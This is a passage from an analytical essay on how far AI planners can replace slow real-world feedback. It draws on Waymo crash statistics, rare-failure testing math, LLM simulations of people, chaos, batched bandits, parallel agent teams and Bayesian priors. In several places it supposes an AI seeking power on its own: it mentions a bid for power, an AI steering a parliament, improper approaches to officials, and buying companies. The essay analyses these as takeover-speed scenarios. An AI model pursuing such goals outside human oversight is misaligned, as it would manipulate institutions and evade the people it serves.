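Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check it because the company bases its counts on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data. In January, Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) questioned whether anyone had shown a safety benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since done its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the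 kind people normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not analyze Waymo's competitors in the same way because they do not publish their mileage.

Despite Waymo's good average, certain failures have continued after a software update meant to fix them. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past them. Waymo said it had finished updating its software in November 2025. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, and that most of the incidents had occurred after it. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important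 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles three weeks later because some had entered closed freeway lanes or had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

A Waymo spokesperson declined to tell TTNews whether the company had simulated encounters with stopped school buses, or a power cut like the one that disrupted its San Francisco service in December 2025. Problems with both appeared on real streets. Waymo may have missed ordinary cases that it could have simulated, or its software may have passed in simulation and then failed on the road.

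Waymo concludes that there is "no substitute" for miles driven without a human in the car. That conclusion favors Waymo, which has more of those miles than its rivals. But Waymo would also save time and money by replacing road testing with simulation wherever it could, and it still drives millions of miles a week.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even a perfect driver would need a long time to prove that it was safe. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing some failure in each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very nearly e^(−*pn*). To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, a tester wants this chance to be 5 percent or less. That requires *pn* to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

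*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

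Waymo alone has now driven almost 275 million miles, but it acknowledges that this is too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies in them. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. The human death rate that Waymo has to beat also differs between cities and roads.

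Revising the software also makes testing harder, because miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the change did not make it worse. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, which is normal in vehicle safety research. Judging by its totals, its fleet covered about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If the company replaced a version after eight weeks, that version would have driven 28 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that its death rate was below about ten times the human rate. An AI that revises its plan after every round faces the same problem whenever a rare failure could ruin the plan.

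### When less exposure is enough

Testing safety takes fewer miles when it relies on events more frequent than deaths. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so a fleet could show that it did no worse by driving about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo drives that far in four weeks. Near misses are more frequent still. But these counts are proxies for deaths, and they work only if the ratio between the frequent event and deaths is known and stable.

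Waymo's results show the risk of estimating serious crashes from the number of injury crashes. About 1 in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers causes a serious injury or a death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate would have been too high for Waymo, but it could be too low for a different system, which might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

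Testers can make rare events frequent in simulation. For example, they can let simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes a thousand times as often as real drivers do, then divide the crash count by a thousand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a version of this method that starts from known causes of human error and adjusts how often each occurs until the simulated crashes resemble the real mix. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records.

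That close match is partly a result of the adjustment. It usefully shows that the simulator can reproduce the crashes people already have, but it does not establish how often a new kind of driver would crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make simulated crashes more realistic by using records of how drivers brake and swerve before a collision, since existing simulations get some of this behaviour wrong.

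Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers, to get evidence about deaths without waiting for them. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, but it does not cover mistakes that only the software would make, such as stopping for a school bus and then driving past it, because there are no human crashes from which to reconstruct them.

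Testers may also start with good reasons to believe that a car is safe. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that people should judge test miles by how much they add to developers' existing confidence, since nobody builds such a vehicle without many precautions. Suppose, for simplicity, that a car's death rate must be either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. Someone who starts out undecided needs about 220 million miles without a death to become 99 percent sure of the lower rate. Someone who is already 90 percent sure needs about 115 million. That prior confidence roughly halves the test miles needed, provided it was justified.

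### Simulated people and institutions

Customers, voters and officials take much longer to respond than a car on a road, so a planner would gain a great deal from simulating them. The usual method is to ask a language model how a particular person would answer. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is the best-known attempt. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer.

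Park and colleagues compared these answers with the participants' own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. People contradict themselves, so the researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later. The participants matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Their simulated versions matched those answers about 69 percent of the time, or 85 percent as often. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored about 71 percent on the same relative scale. The interviews helped much less in predicting how people would play games with real money, where the relative score was 0.66.

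Predicting the average effect of an experiment is easier than predicting how an individual will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers showed different people different messages and measured the effect. The predicted effects correlated with the 476 real ones at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have read, the correlation was 0.90. However, the experiments recorded survey answers given minutes after reading something, and the model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

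Researchers ran harder tests in 2025. A team that included the marketing researcher Olivier Toubia built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and the detailed personal data hardly improved predictions of the average answer. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025), Gao, Lee and colleagues had models play a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 dollars and earns a bonus for asking exactly one dollar less than the opponent. Most people think two or three steps ahead in this game, but most of the models did not choose as people do.

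Evidence about policies and other interventions in daily life is more limited. Chen, Hu and Lu, in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), asked a model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, and it was right 78 percent of the time. It did worse on questions involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The model had probably read about many of these experiments in training, so the figure may overstate how well it would do on a policy nobody has tried.

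Simulation could already save some test rounds for a company choosing between two advertisements, because the company needs to predict only the average response of thousands of people. It is less useful for a plan that depends on a single judge, minister or FDA reviewer, because the models predicted individual responses poorly.

Reed argues that better models would not remove the limit, because buyers in a market often discover what they want only when someone offers it to them. The information that a simulator needs therefore does not exist until a real product is on sale. Reed admits that the point is speculative. It is also weaker than it seems, because people usually react to new things in ways that resemble their reactions to older ones, and a model can learn from those. The argument is strongest for actions with no close precedent, such as a bid for power by an AI. People in a simulation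 of such a bid would also be using their own AI advisers, and a model would have little history of those advisers' advice to learn from.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

For some systems even an excellent model gives little warning. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any error in the measurements eventually swamps the forecast. Suppose errors grow tenfold every five days. A forecast that starts with an error *e* becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which takes

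5 × log₁₀(*E*/*e*) days.

If the starting error is a hundredth of the level that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts 10 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds five days, so measurements a thousand times better add 15 days, and measurements a million times better add 30.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran two of the best forecasting models from almost identical starting states. They found that a tenfold reduction in today's measurement errors would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Further reductions would soon stop helping, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. AI models can now produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute, where older methods needed a supercomputer, but the faster computation doesn't reduce the measurement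 errors in the starting data.

A planner can still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast rain for a given day next year, but engineers know roughly how high a flood wall must be. If a plan depends only on such statistics, the planner can test it in simulation instead of waiting for real-world results. The planner has to wait if the plan depends on a particular event months away, such as which of two candidates will win a close election.

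The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base an argument about AI risk on this limit in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They distinguish tasks with quick feedback, where more computing power brings large gains, from long-range planning in an unpredictable world. Beyond a certain horizon, they argue, extra intelligence helps little, because a simple rule of thumb does about as well as an elaborate plan. People using AI tools for short-range tasks could therefore compete with an AI that has long-range goals of its own.

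A planner can choose to enter situations it can predict. A chess player who is ahead exchanges pieces, because a simpler position gives the opponent fewer ways to surprise them. A company that cannot forecast the price of steel signs a contract that fixes it. Chaos can even help, since a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used very little fuel to send a spacecraft to a comet. They nudged it slightly at sensitive points in its orbit, so that the Moon's gravity provided most of the change in course.

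Steering in this way requires prompt feedback. An error that grows tenfold in five days doubles in a day and a half. By Åström's rule for balancing a stick, holding such a system steady would require information less than about 18 hours old. The spacecraft's engineers could track it by radio and knew the laws of its motion precisely, but an AI trying to steer a parliament would have neither advantage. Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict, as a poker player does by bluffing at random. Only a company with enough money and reputation can sign the fixed-price contract, so an AI that is just starting out has the fewest ways to make its surroundings predictable.

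### What would count as evidence

How far simulation can replace real experience is partly an empirical question. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks AI companies may reach very general abilities by training AI on games, code and simulated tasks, with little real-world practice. Narayanan thinks much of the learning has to happen in real organisations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), they discussed which observations would favour one view over the other.

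Cotra and Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would be evidence against a speed limit. If training on tasks with plentiful, easily collected data carried over to messy real ones, or if developers built convincing simulations, the wait for real-world data would matter much less. Cotra suggested that after ten million rounds of practice on video games, an AI might need ten thousand examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would develop a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory, and gave as examples driving, planning a wedding, or talking to a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint. A general personal assistant that worked reliably as soon as someone switched it on would also shift his view a great deal, even if it were at first too slow and expensive to sell.

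Cotra was also interested in what happens inside the AI companies. Narayanan said that if they let their own systems lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money, that would be strong evidence that wider effects could arrive suddenly. He wanted the comparison to include the consequences of mistakes. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes an hour, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money. Agents do better where errors do little harm.

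Since then, evidence from driving has given each of them some support. Waymo's newest simulator uses general videos to create events its cars have never encountered, applying easily collected data to a physical task. But the company discovered only by driving on real roads that its cars mishandled closed freeway lanes and police signals. OpenAI's robot hand had already passed a small version of Narayanan's test in 2018 by turning a block, a skill it learned entirely in simulation, though that task involves no other people and dropping the block harms nobody.

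For office work the evidence is harder to interpret. In May 2026, Reed reported seeing no convincing sign that practice on one kind of task carried over widely to others. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single observed weakness in a model. Developers would not need to pay for this work if skills transferred easily, but they might still pay for it if skills transferred moderately well, because a week of one engineer's time costs little compared with a frontier model.

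AI agents have become much better at long office tasks since the conversation, which is what Cotra expected to see if transfer worked. But developers have also trained them on large numbers of these tasks and do not publish the full list. Cotra herself pointed out that nobody outside a company can measure transfer without knowing what the model practised on. Second Thoughts describes another possibility, that an AI that became superhuman at writing software would pick up general planning and self-correction skills on the way and then need little feedback to learn other work. An outside test of that idea would need a job that the developers had verifiably left out of training, and a client willing to let the AI make its first mistakes on a real case.

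## Trying many things at once

Where a simulation isn't good enough, a planner can still save rounds through *parallel action*, which means taking many real actions in the same round and learning from all of them together. The laboratory that tested Claude's protein designs did this and found binders in a single round, although most of the designs failed.

### What a saved round costs

Suppose the battery team's coating machine has a million pressure settings. Cells last at any setting up to some limit and fail above it, and the limit could be any of the million. Testing a cell takes 60 days.

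If the team tests one cell per round, it starts at the middle setting. The result rules out half of the million possible positions for the threshold, and the team then tests the middle of what remains. Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the team tests nine cells per round, it can space them evenly and split the range into ten parts. The results show which part contains the threshold, and six rounds narrow it to one position. In general, *m* tests per round split the range into *m* + 1 parts, so the team needs the smallest number of rounds *r* for which (*m* + 1)^*r* is at least a million.

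| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1,200 days |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 600 days |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 360 days |
| 3 | 99 | 297 | 180 days |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 | 120 days |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 60 days |

Ten extra cells cut the project from 20 rounds to 10, but each further round removed takes more extra cells than the last. Going from two rounds to one takes nearly a million extra cells and saves 60 days. Most of those cells are wasted, because the team could work out every other result from two cells at neighboring settings, one that lasted and one that failed.

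Running tests in parallel is wasteful because they are chosen without knowing earlier results, so the waste depends on how much each result would have helped. Suppose one key in a million opens a lock, and a failed key gives no information about the others. One person trying the keys in turn needs half a million attempts on average. A million people, each trying a different key on a copy of the lock, finish in one round with only twice as many attempts. Most real searches fall between this case and one in which each result greatly narrows the search. A failed drug molecule, for example, is some evidence against similar molecules but little evidence about very different ones.

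### Learning in batches

In a clinical trial, testing has another drawback, because some patients get the worse treatment. Statisticians treat this as a *bandit problem* (named after slot machines), in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it does not know. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied how much regret (the loss compared with always choosing the best option) grows when the learner must treat patients in a few large batches, each a round of parallel action, and sees the results only after each batch ends.

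One method splits each batch of patients evenly between two treatments, then checks whether one is clearly better. If so, all later patients get that one. If neither is clearly better when the last batch begins, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the better average so far.

How much benefit the learner loses depends heavily on batch size. Suppose there are *T* patients in two batches, the first with *n* patients, and the treatments differ by at most one unit of benefit per patient. If the difference is large, the learner can lose about *n* units during the first batch. If it is smaller than about 1/√*n*, the learner can't detect it from the first batch and may give nearly all *T* patients the worse treatment, losing about *T*/√*n* units. The two losses are equal when *n* = *T*^(2/3). With a million patients, the first batch should have about 10,000, and the worst-case regret is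 then also about 10,000 units.

With *M* well-chosen batches and *T* patients, the worst-case regret is about *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*))), ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors. For a million patients, that is about 2,700 with three batches, 1,600 with four and 1,250 with five, compared with about 1,000 for a learner who sees every patient's result before treating the next. Perchet and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better with the same number of batches. Squaring the number of patients adds only one batch to the number needed to come close to the fully sequential result.

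Using fewer batches can save decades. One study they discuss measured whether people had a sexually transmitted infection six months after an intervention. With their batch sizes, it would take a year and a half, while a standard algorithm that adapts more often could use 56 batches and would take 28 years. In their simulations, that algorithm usually had somewhat lower regret, though in some cases five batches did better than its roughly 50 batches.

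A worst-case guarantee is a modest standard because the worst case arises when the treatments are hard to tell apart. When one treatment is much better, a sequential learner does far better than the guarantee, and matching that performance takes more batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the worst-case result to any number of options and finds that matching the sequential learner in these easier cases takes about the logarithm of *T* batches, or 14 for a million patients. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), a simple method with *B* batches has a guarantee about *T*^(1/*B*) times worse than the sequential one. For a million patients, that factor is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three and 10 with six, the same as the numbers of parts in the threshold search.

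Even fewer batches can be enough when a result for one option also gives information about others. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) covers options whose value is a weighted sum of known features, such as a drug's dose and timing. As the number of trials grows without limit, three batches on average are enough to achieve the lowest possible regret, and no method can achieve it with fewer.

All these results assume that the list of options is fixed, that each option's average reward never changes, and that a choice affects only its own result. The last assumption fails for most plans. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with *H* successive steps, where each action helps determine the situation at the next step. The number of batches needed grows roughly in proportion to *H*. For a task with 100 steps, ten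 possible actions at each step and a million attempts, the paper's lower bound is about 17 batches, again leaving out constants. A million attempts are enough to try every sequence of six actions, so each batch can explore only about six steps beyond what the learner already knows how to reach. Similarly, a new factory owner can't practise handling customer complaints before the factory has made anything. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the number of batches must also rise, though extremely slowly, with the number of features that describe the situation.

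### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

In a bandit problem the options exist before the learning starts, but researchers have to think of their own, and two teams may think of the same one. The economist Phil Trammell starts from this problem of duplication in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can do everything twice. But repeating the same research adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first result.

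The usual growth models set no upper limit on speed. If 100 engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in a year, 200 million could do it in ten minutes according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, which raises research effort to the power of 0.75.

Trammell uses the example of a robot factory to argue that adding people can't speed up progress without limit. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, but without one, they still have to work through these steps in sequence, however many engineers there are.

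Trammell calls whatever lets people divide, coordinate and recombine research *parallelization technology*. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use. The second amount can grow, since engineers with better robots might rebuild a factory much faster. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automated research could change that by adding researchers faster than anyone finds ways to organise them.

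What happens to growth then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are right, and growth can keep accelerating.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

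Even in AI research, a company can't run every possible experiment at once, however many chips it has. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure big enough to store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run. Each training run also contains computations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a run.

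Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without any training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

He says hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is, though he doesn't claim that it will delay anything. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. At some group size the extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and researchers could measure how far that size rises with better coordination tools. They would have to separate this crowding from the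 ordinary difficulty of improving something that is already good. The academic paper behind the essay also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT built on one another or worked separately, in which case they could all have been made at the same time.

### A hundred agents on one problem

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the first of these. The researchers gave up to 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips or writing a mathematical proof in a form a computer can check. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the copies worked separately, 50 of them achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that 100 did.

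If agents' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in agents improves the best score by less than the last.

Wang and colleagues let agents in a team post notes in a shared forum. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Teammates copied one another, which helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single idea. In one run, six of eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 percent, and beat 100 lone agents on ten of the 12 tasks. Appointing one agent as manager made the teams worse, because the others had to wait for its instructions.

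So how much the same hundred agents achieved depended on how the researchers organised them, as we would expect from Trammell's argument. But the study doesn't isolate his ceiling. Part of the flattening came from scores that had reached the maximum, and the researchers ran the largest teams only one to five times at each size.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) also describes duplicated work among four agents improving the same software. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and the second copies added nothing to the score. The agents shared notes, and one had posted a claim to the second feature, but a claim prevents duplication only if the other agent reads it in time.

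Agents working in parallel can produce ideas faster than they can test them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes more than a thousand agent sessions that wrote programs for graphics chips. Agents queued for a chip to time their programs, yet the chips were busy only about 13 percent of the time, because each agent also held its place on a chip while preparing its program. After a restart that fixed this and several other things, the agents tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same chips. The report attributes the limit to the rate of reliable measurements, but its authors had not yet checked this by varying the number of agents.

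Parallel agents can also beat a single agent on the same budget. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one long-running agent with four that split the same amount of money. The four did better on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on a programming contest problem, but gained nothing on improving the training of a small language model, the task most like Trammell's. The single agent got stuck as its record of past attempts grew, and its changes shrank from about 100 lines of code to a few. The best arrangement on every task was a plan of four rounds, in which four agents worked in parallel and shared their solutions. After each of the first three rounds, they discarded everything except the best solution and started again from it.

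How much time parallel agents save depends on the job. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026), parallel agents changed the quality of finished programs by anywhere from -5 to +18 points. On one task, a group of agents scored 96.6 after 48 minutes, while a single agent took 4.3 hours and $60 to reach 99.0. The group never passed that score, though it ran for eight hours and cost $455.

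Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 NanoGPT runs by 18 models, some lasting eight days. It compares the models but does not vary group size, so it does not answer Trammell's question. All these tasks can also be scored quickly, which is usually not possible in a factory or a clinic.

### If most discoveries are independent

A limit on how many researchers can usefully work on one problem matters less if there are many problems. Amodei's forecast for biology relies on this. He thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, though he accepts that some supply the tools or knowledge for later ones. At his estimate of about one major discovery a year, the next century of biology would produce about a hundred, and separate groups could work on all of them at the same time.

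Suppose an AI is working toward a hundred discoveries, and each needs a year of experiments that more thinking can't shorten. The total time depends on the longest chain of discoveries that must be made in order. If all hundred are independent, they take one year. If they form twenty chains of five, they take five years. If one chain has twenty links, that chain takes twenty years, even if the other eighty discoveries are made in the first year. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years therefore holds only if the important chains have no more than about ten links of a year each.

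His evidence that discoveries are independent is mainly his experience as a biologist, and some of his own examples are linked. He lists mRNA vaccines and genome sequencing as separate advances, but the designers of the Covid-19 vaccines started from a published genetic sequence. A study of which past discoveries depended on which others would test his view, much as the history of NanoGPT would test Trammell's.

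The two views may describe different stages. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests modelling a fast-growing population of AI researchers as doing the most easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder and harder to divide. Biology might then produce many independent discoveries in a few years and slow down once most of the remaining work consisted of long chains of steps that must be done in order.

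### Systems that allow one attempt at a time

A plan that depends on people can involve trying many things at once if there are many people and they have little to do with one another. A company can send a thousand versions of a message to different customers, or offer forty phone case designs and keep the three that sell. An AI with a little money could open a hundred small online shops. These cases fit the assumptions of a bandit problem fairly well.

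Now suppose the unknown threshold is the lowest price at which a particular owner would sell a company. If a buyer makes 999 offers at once, only the highest matters. Making them one at a time also works badly, because the owner learns from each new bid how keen the buyer is, and the lowest price they would accept changes.

Attempts can also interfere when they reach different people. For example, 200 sellers might each sell ten items a day in a market where total demand is fixed at 2,000. In an experiment, half the sellers cut their prices and now sell 11 items each, while the others sell nine. The discount appears to raise sales by 22 percent, but if every seller adopts it, each sells ten again at a lower price. The apparent gain came from customers moving from one group to the other, and a larger experiment would not remove the error.

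Many of the most important decisions can't be tried in several versions at once. A drug company can apply to the American, European and Japanese regulators at the same time, but it can't send the FDA ten versions of one application to see which the agency prefers. A country has one national law on a subject. Supporters of a policy can try different versions in several American states at once, but only on matters that states control, and some legislatures seldom meet. The Texas legislature holds a regular session of at most 140 days every two years, so supporters of a bill that fails there usually have to wait for the next session. Two companies can merge only once, and other possible buyers learn from a failed bid what the bidder thought the target was worth.

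The legal campaign against school segregation in the United States used both sequential and parallel lawsuits. Lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, won Supreme Court rulings against segregation in law and graduate schools in 1938 and 1950. They could then cite these rulings when they challenged segregation in ordinary public schools. They brought those challenges in parallel, with cases from Kansas, South Carolina, Virginia, Delaware and Washington, D.C. But the Supreme Court took up the five cases together and decided them all on one day in 1954, in favour of the pupils, so the lawyers got only one verdict from five sets of facts. A defeat would have counted against them in all five places and made the next case harder to win.

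An unsuccessful attempt can change the response to later ones in other ways. Voters who reject a proposal in a referendum may resent a second vote on it, and officials who catch one improper approach may look for others. A planner who needs ten attempts to influence a parliament can't assume that it will respond to the tenth as it did to the first. The threshold search therefore overstates what parallel action can do here, since it assumes that the threshold stays fixed and that people don't object to being tested.

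### The slowest attempt

Running actions in parallel reduces the number of rounds in a plan but leaves the feedback delay in each round mostly unchanged. If a treatment's effect on survival shows only after five years, testing a thousand treatments at once still takes five years.

Running many trials at once can shorten the wait if their lengths vary and one success is enough. Suppose each trial takes five years plus a random delay that averages one year, such as the wait for a rare event. A single trial takes six years on average. If a hundred start together, the first finishes after about five years and four days on average, which saves almost a year for a planner who can act on that result. A planner who needs to compare all hundred must wait about ten years on average for the last, and adding more trials lengthens that wait.

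Staggering the starts does not help either. A company that begins a new five-year trial every month will get a result every month after five years, but it will have started sixty trials before it sees the first result. If that result reveals a mistake in the design, the other fifty-nine trials may contain it too.

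## Knowing more before acting

A planner can also save rounds of feedback by knowing more at the start. A drug applicant who has read the FDA's old rejection letters may need one review instead of three. We can use odds to calculate how many rounds a better prior saves and how many a bad one adds.

### Odds and the number of tests

Suppose the battery team thinks, correctly, that an additive makes cells last longer. The team has one test rig, so it must run its 60-day tests one at a time. Each test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the additive works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, each result makes the odds that the additive works ten times higher. The team will build a factory once the odds reach 99 to 1.

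If the team picked the additive blindly from a catalogue of a thousand, the odds start at 1:999. Four results bring them to about 10:1 and a fifth to about 100:1. If an AI had first read everything published on similar additives and narrowed the list to ten, the odds would start at 1:9, and three tests would be enough to reach about 100:1.

| Odds before the first test | Tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
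| 1:999,999 | 8 | 480 days |
| 1:999 | 5 | 300 days |
| 1:9 | 3 | 180 days |
| 1:1 | 2 | 120 days |
| 10:1 | 1 | 60 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the starting odds saves one test. With five rigs, though, the team could run five tests at once, and a better prior would reduce the number of rigs it needs instead of the time. A better prior shortens a plan mostly when tests must run one after another, as when the planner has only one regulator or legislature to deal with.

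A confident but wrong prior takes more rounds of testing to correct. Suppose the AI gives odds of 999:1 that an additive works when it actually ruins the cells. Those odds are already past the team's threshold, so the AI builds the factory without a test and learns of the mistake from customers. If it does test, it needs five bad results to reach 99:1 against the additive, while an undecided team needs two. An AI that gave the truth a probability of zero would never reach it, because each result multiplies the odds by ten, and ten times zero is still zero.

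Nineteenth-century astronomers made this kind of mistake. In 1846 they had found Neptune by assuming that Newton's law of gravity was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. When Mercury's orbit also turned out to drift, they assumed there was another unseen planet, named it Vulcan, and searched for it for decades. They had good reason to trust Newton's law, but trusting it led them to look for a planet that didn't exist.

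### The reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on knowledge and reasoning than anyone else in this debate. On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book, they concede the point behind Amdahl's law, that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because such minds would sometimes have to wait for results. But they argue that a fast mind can reduce the waiting by thinking more.

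Some of their suggestions shorten the wait: the AI might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or a device that runs experiments faster. For example, it could ask a laboratory for one bacterium carrying the genes for every drug it wants to make, instead of ordering each separately. Such devices need their own rounds of development, as the mRNA vaccines did.

Other suggestions have the AI think more about how to interpret results. It could change many things in one experiment and work out their separate effects afterwards, or run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. Together, four tests that each double the odds of a hypothesis raise them 16-fold, somewhat more than one test that raises them tenfold. Combining tests this way works only if their errors are independent. Quick tests on rats, however many, would all share any error caused by differences between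 rats and people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Software engineers release imperfect programs and fix faults as they appear, because changes cost little. A space probe is expensive and can't be retrieved, so its builders spend a long time getting it right. They fit in as many experiments as they can and include general-purpose instruments that scientists can direct from Earth when they have a new idea. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that people already replace trial and error with forethought when errors are expensive, and that an AI could do this much better.

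The comparison holds for the engineering, which rests on well-known physics and years of ground tests, but less well for what the probes are sent to discover. The two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976 carried very carefully planned experiments. One experiment gave the result its designers had expected from living microbes, but another instrument found no organic molecules that scientists could attribute to Mars. In 2008, 32 years later, another lander found perchlorate in the soil, a salt that can destroy organic molecules when heated, which may explain the conflict. The Viking team had no reason to plan for it.

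The boldest suggestion is that an AI could skip the test. It could take its ten best guesses, work out what it would do in each case, and build a device that works whichever guess is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the builders of the GPS satellites did this by including two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The best-documented case is slightly different. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained about 38 microseconds a day, close to what Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. Building for both cases saved them a second launch, but they still had to run one test to find out which case they were in.

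A device like this works only if the truth is among the ten guesses and one device can hold all ten responses. A satellite can carry a switch that selects between responses, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty can't do both while it waits to learn which is wiser.

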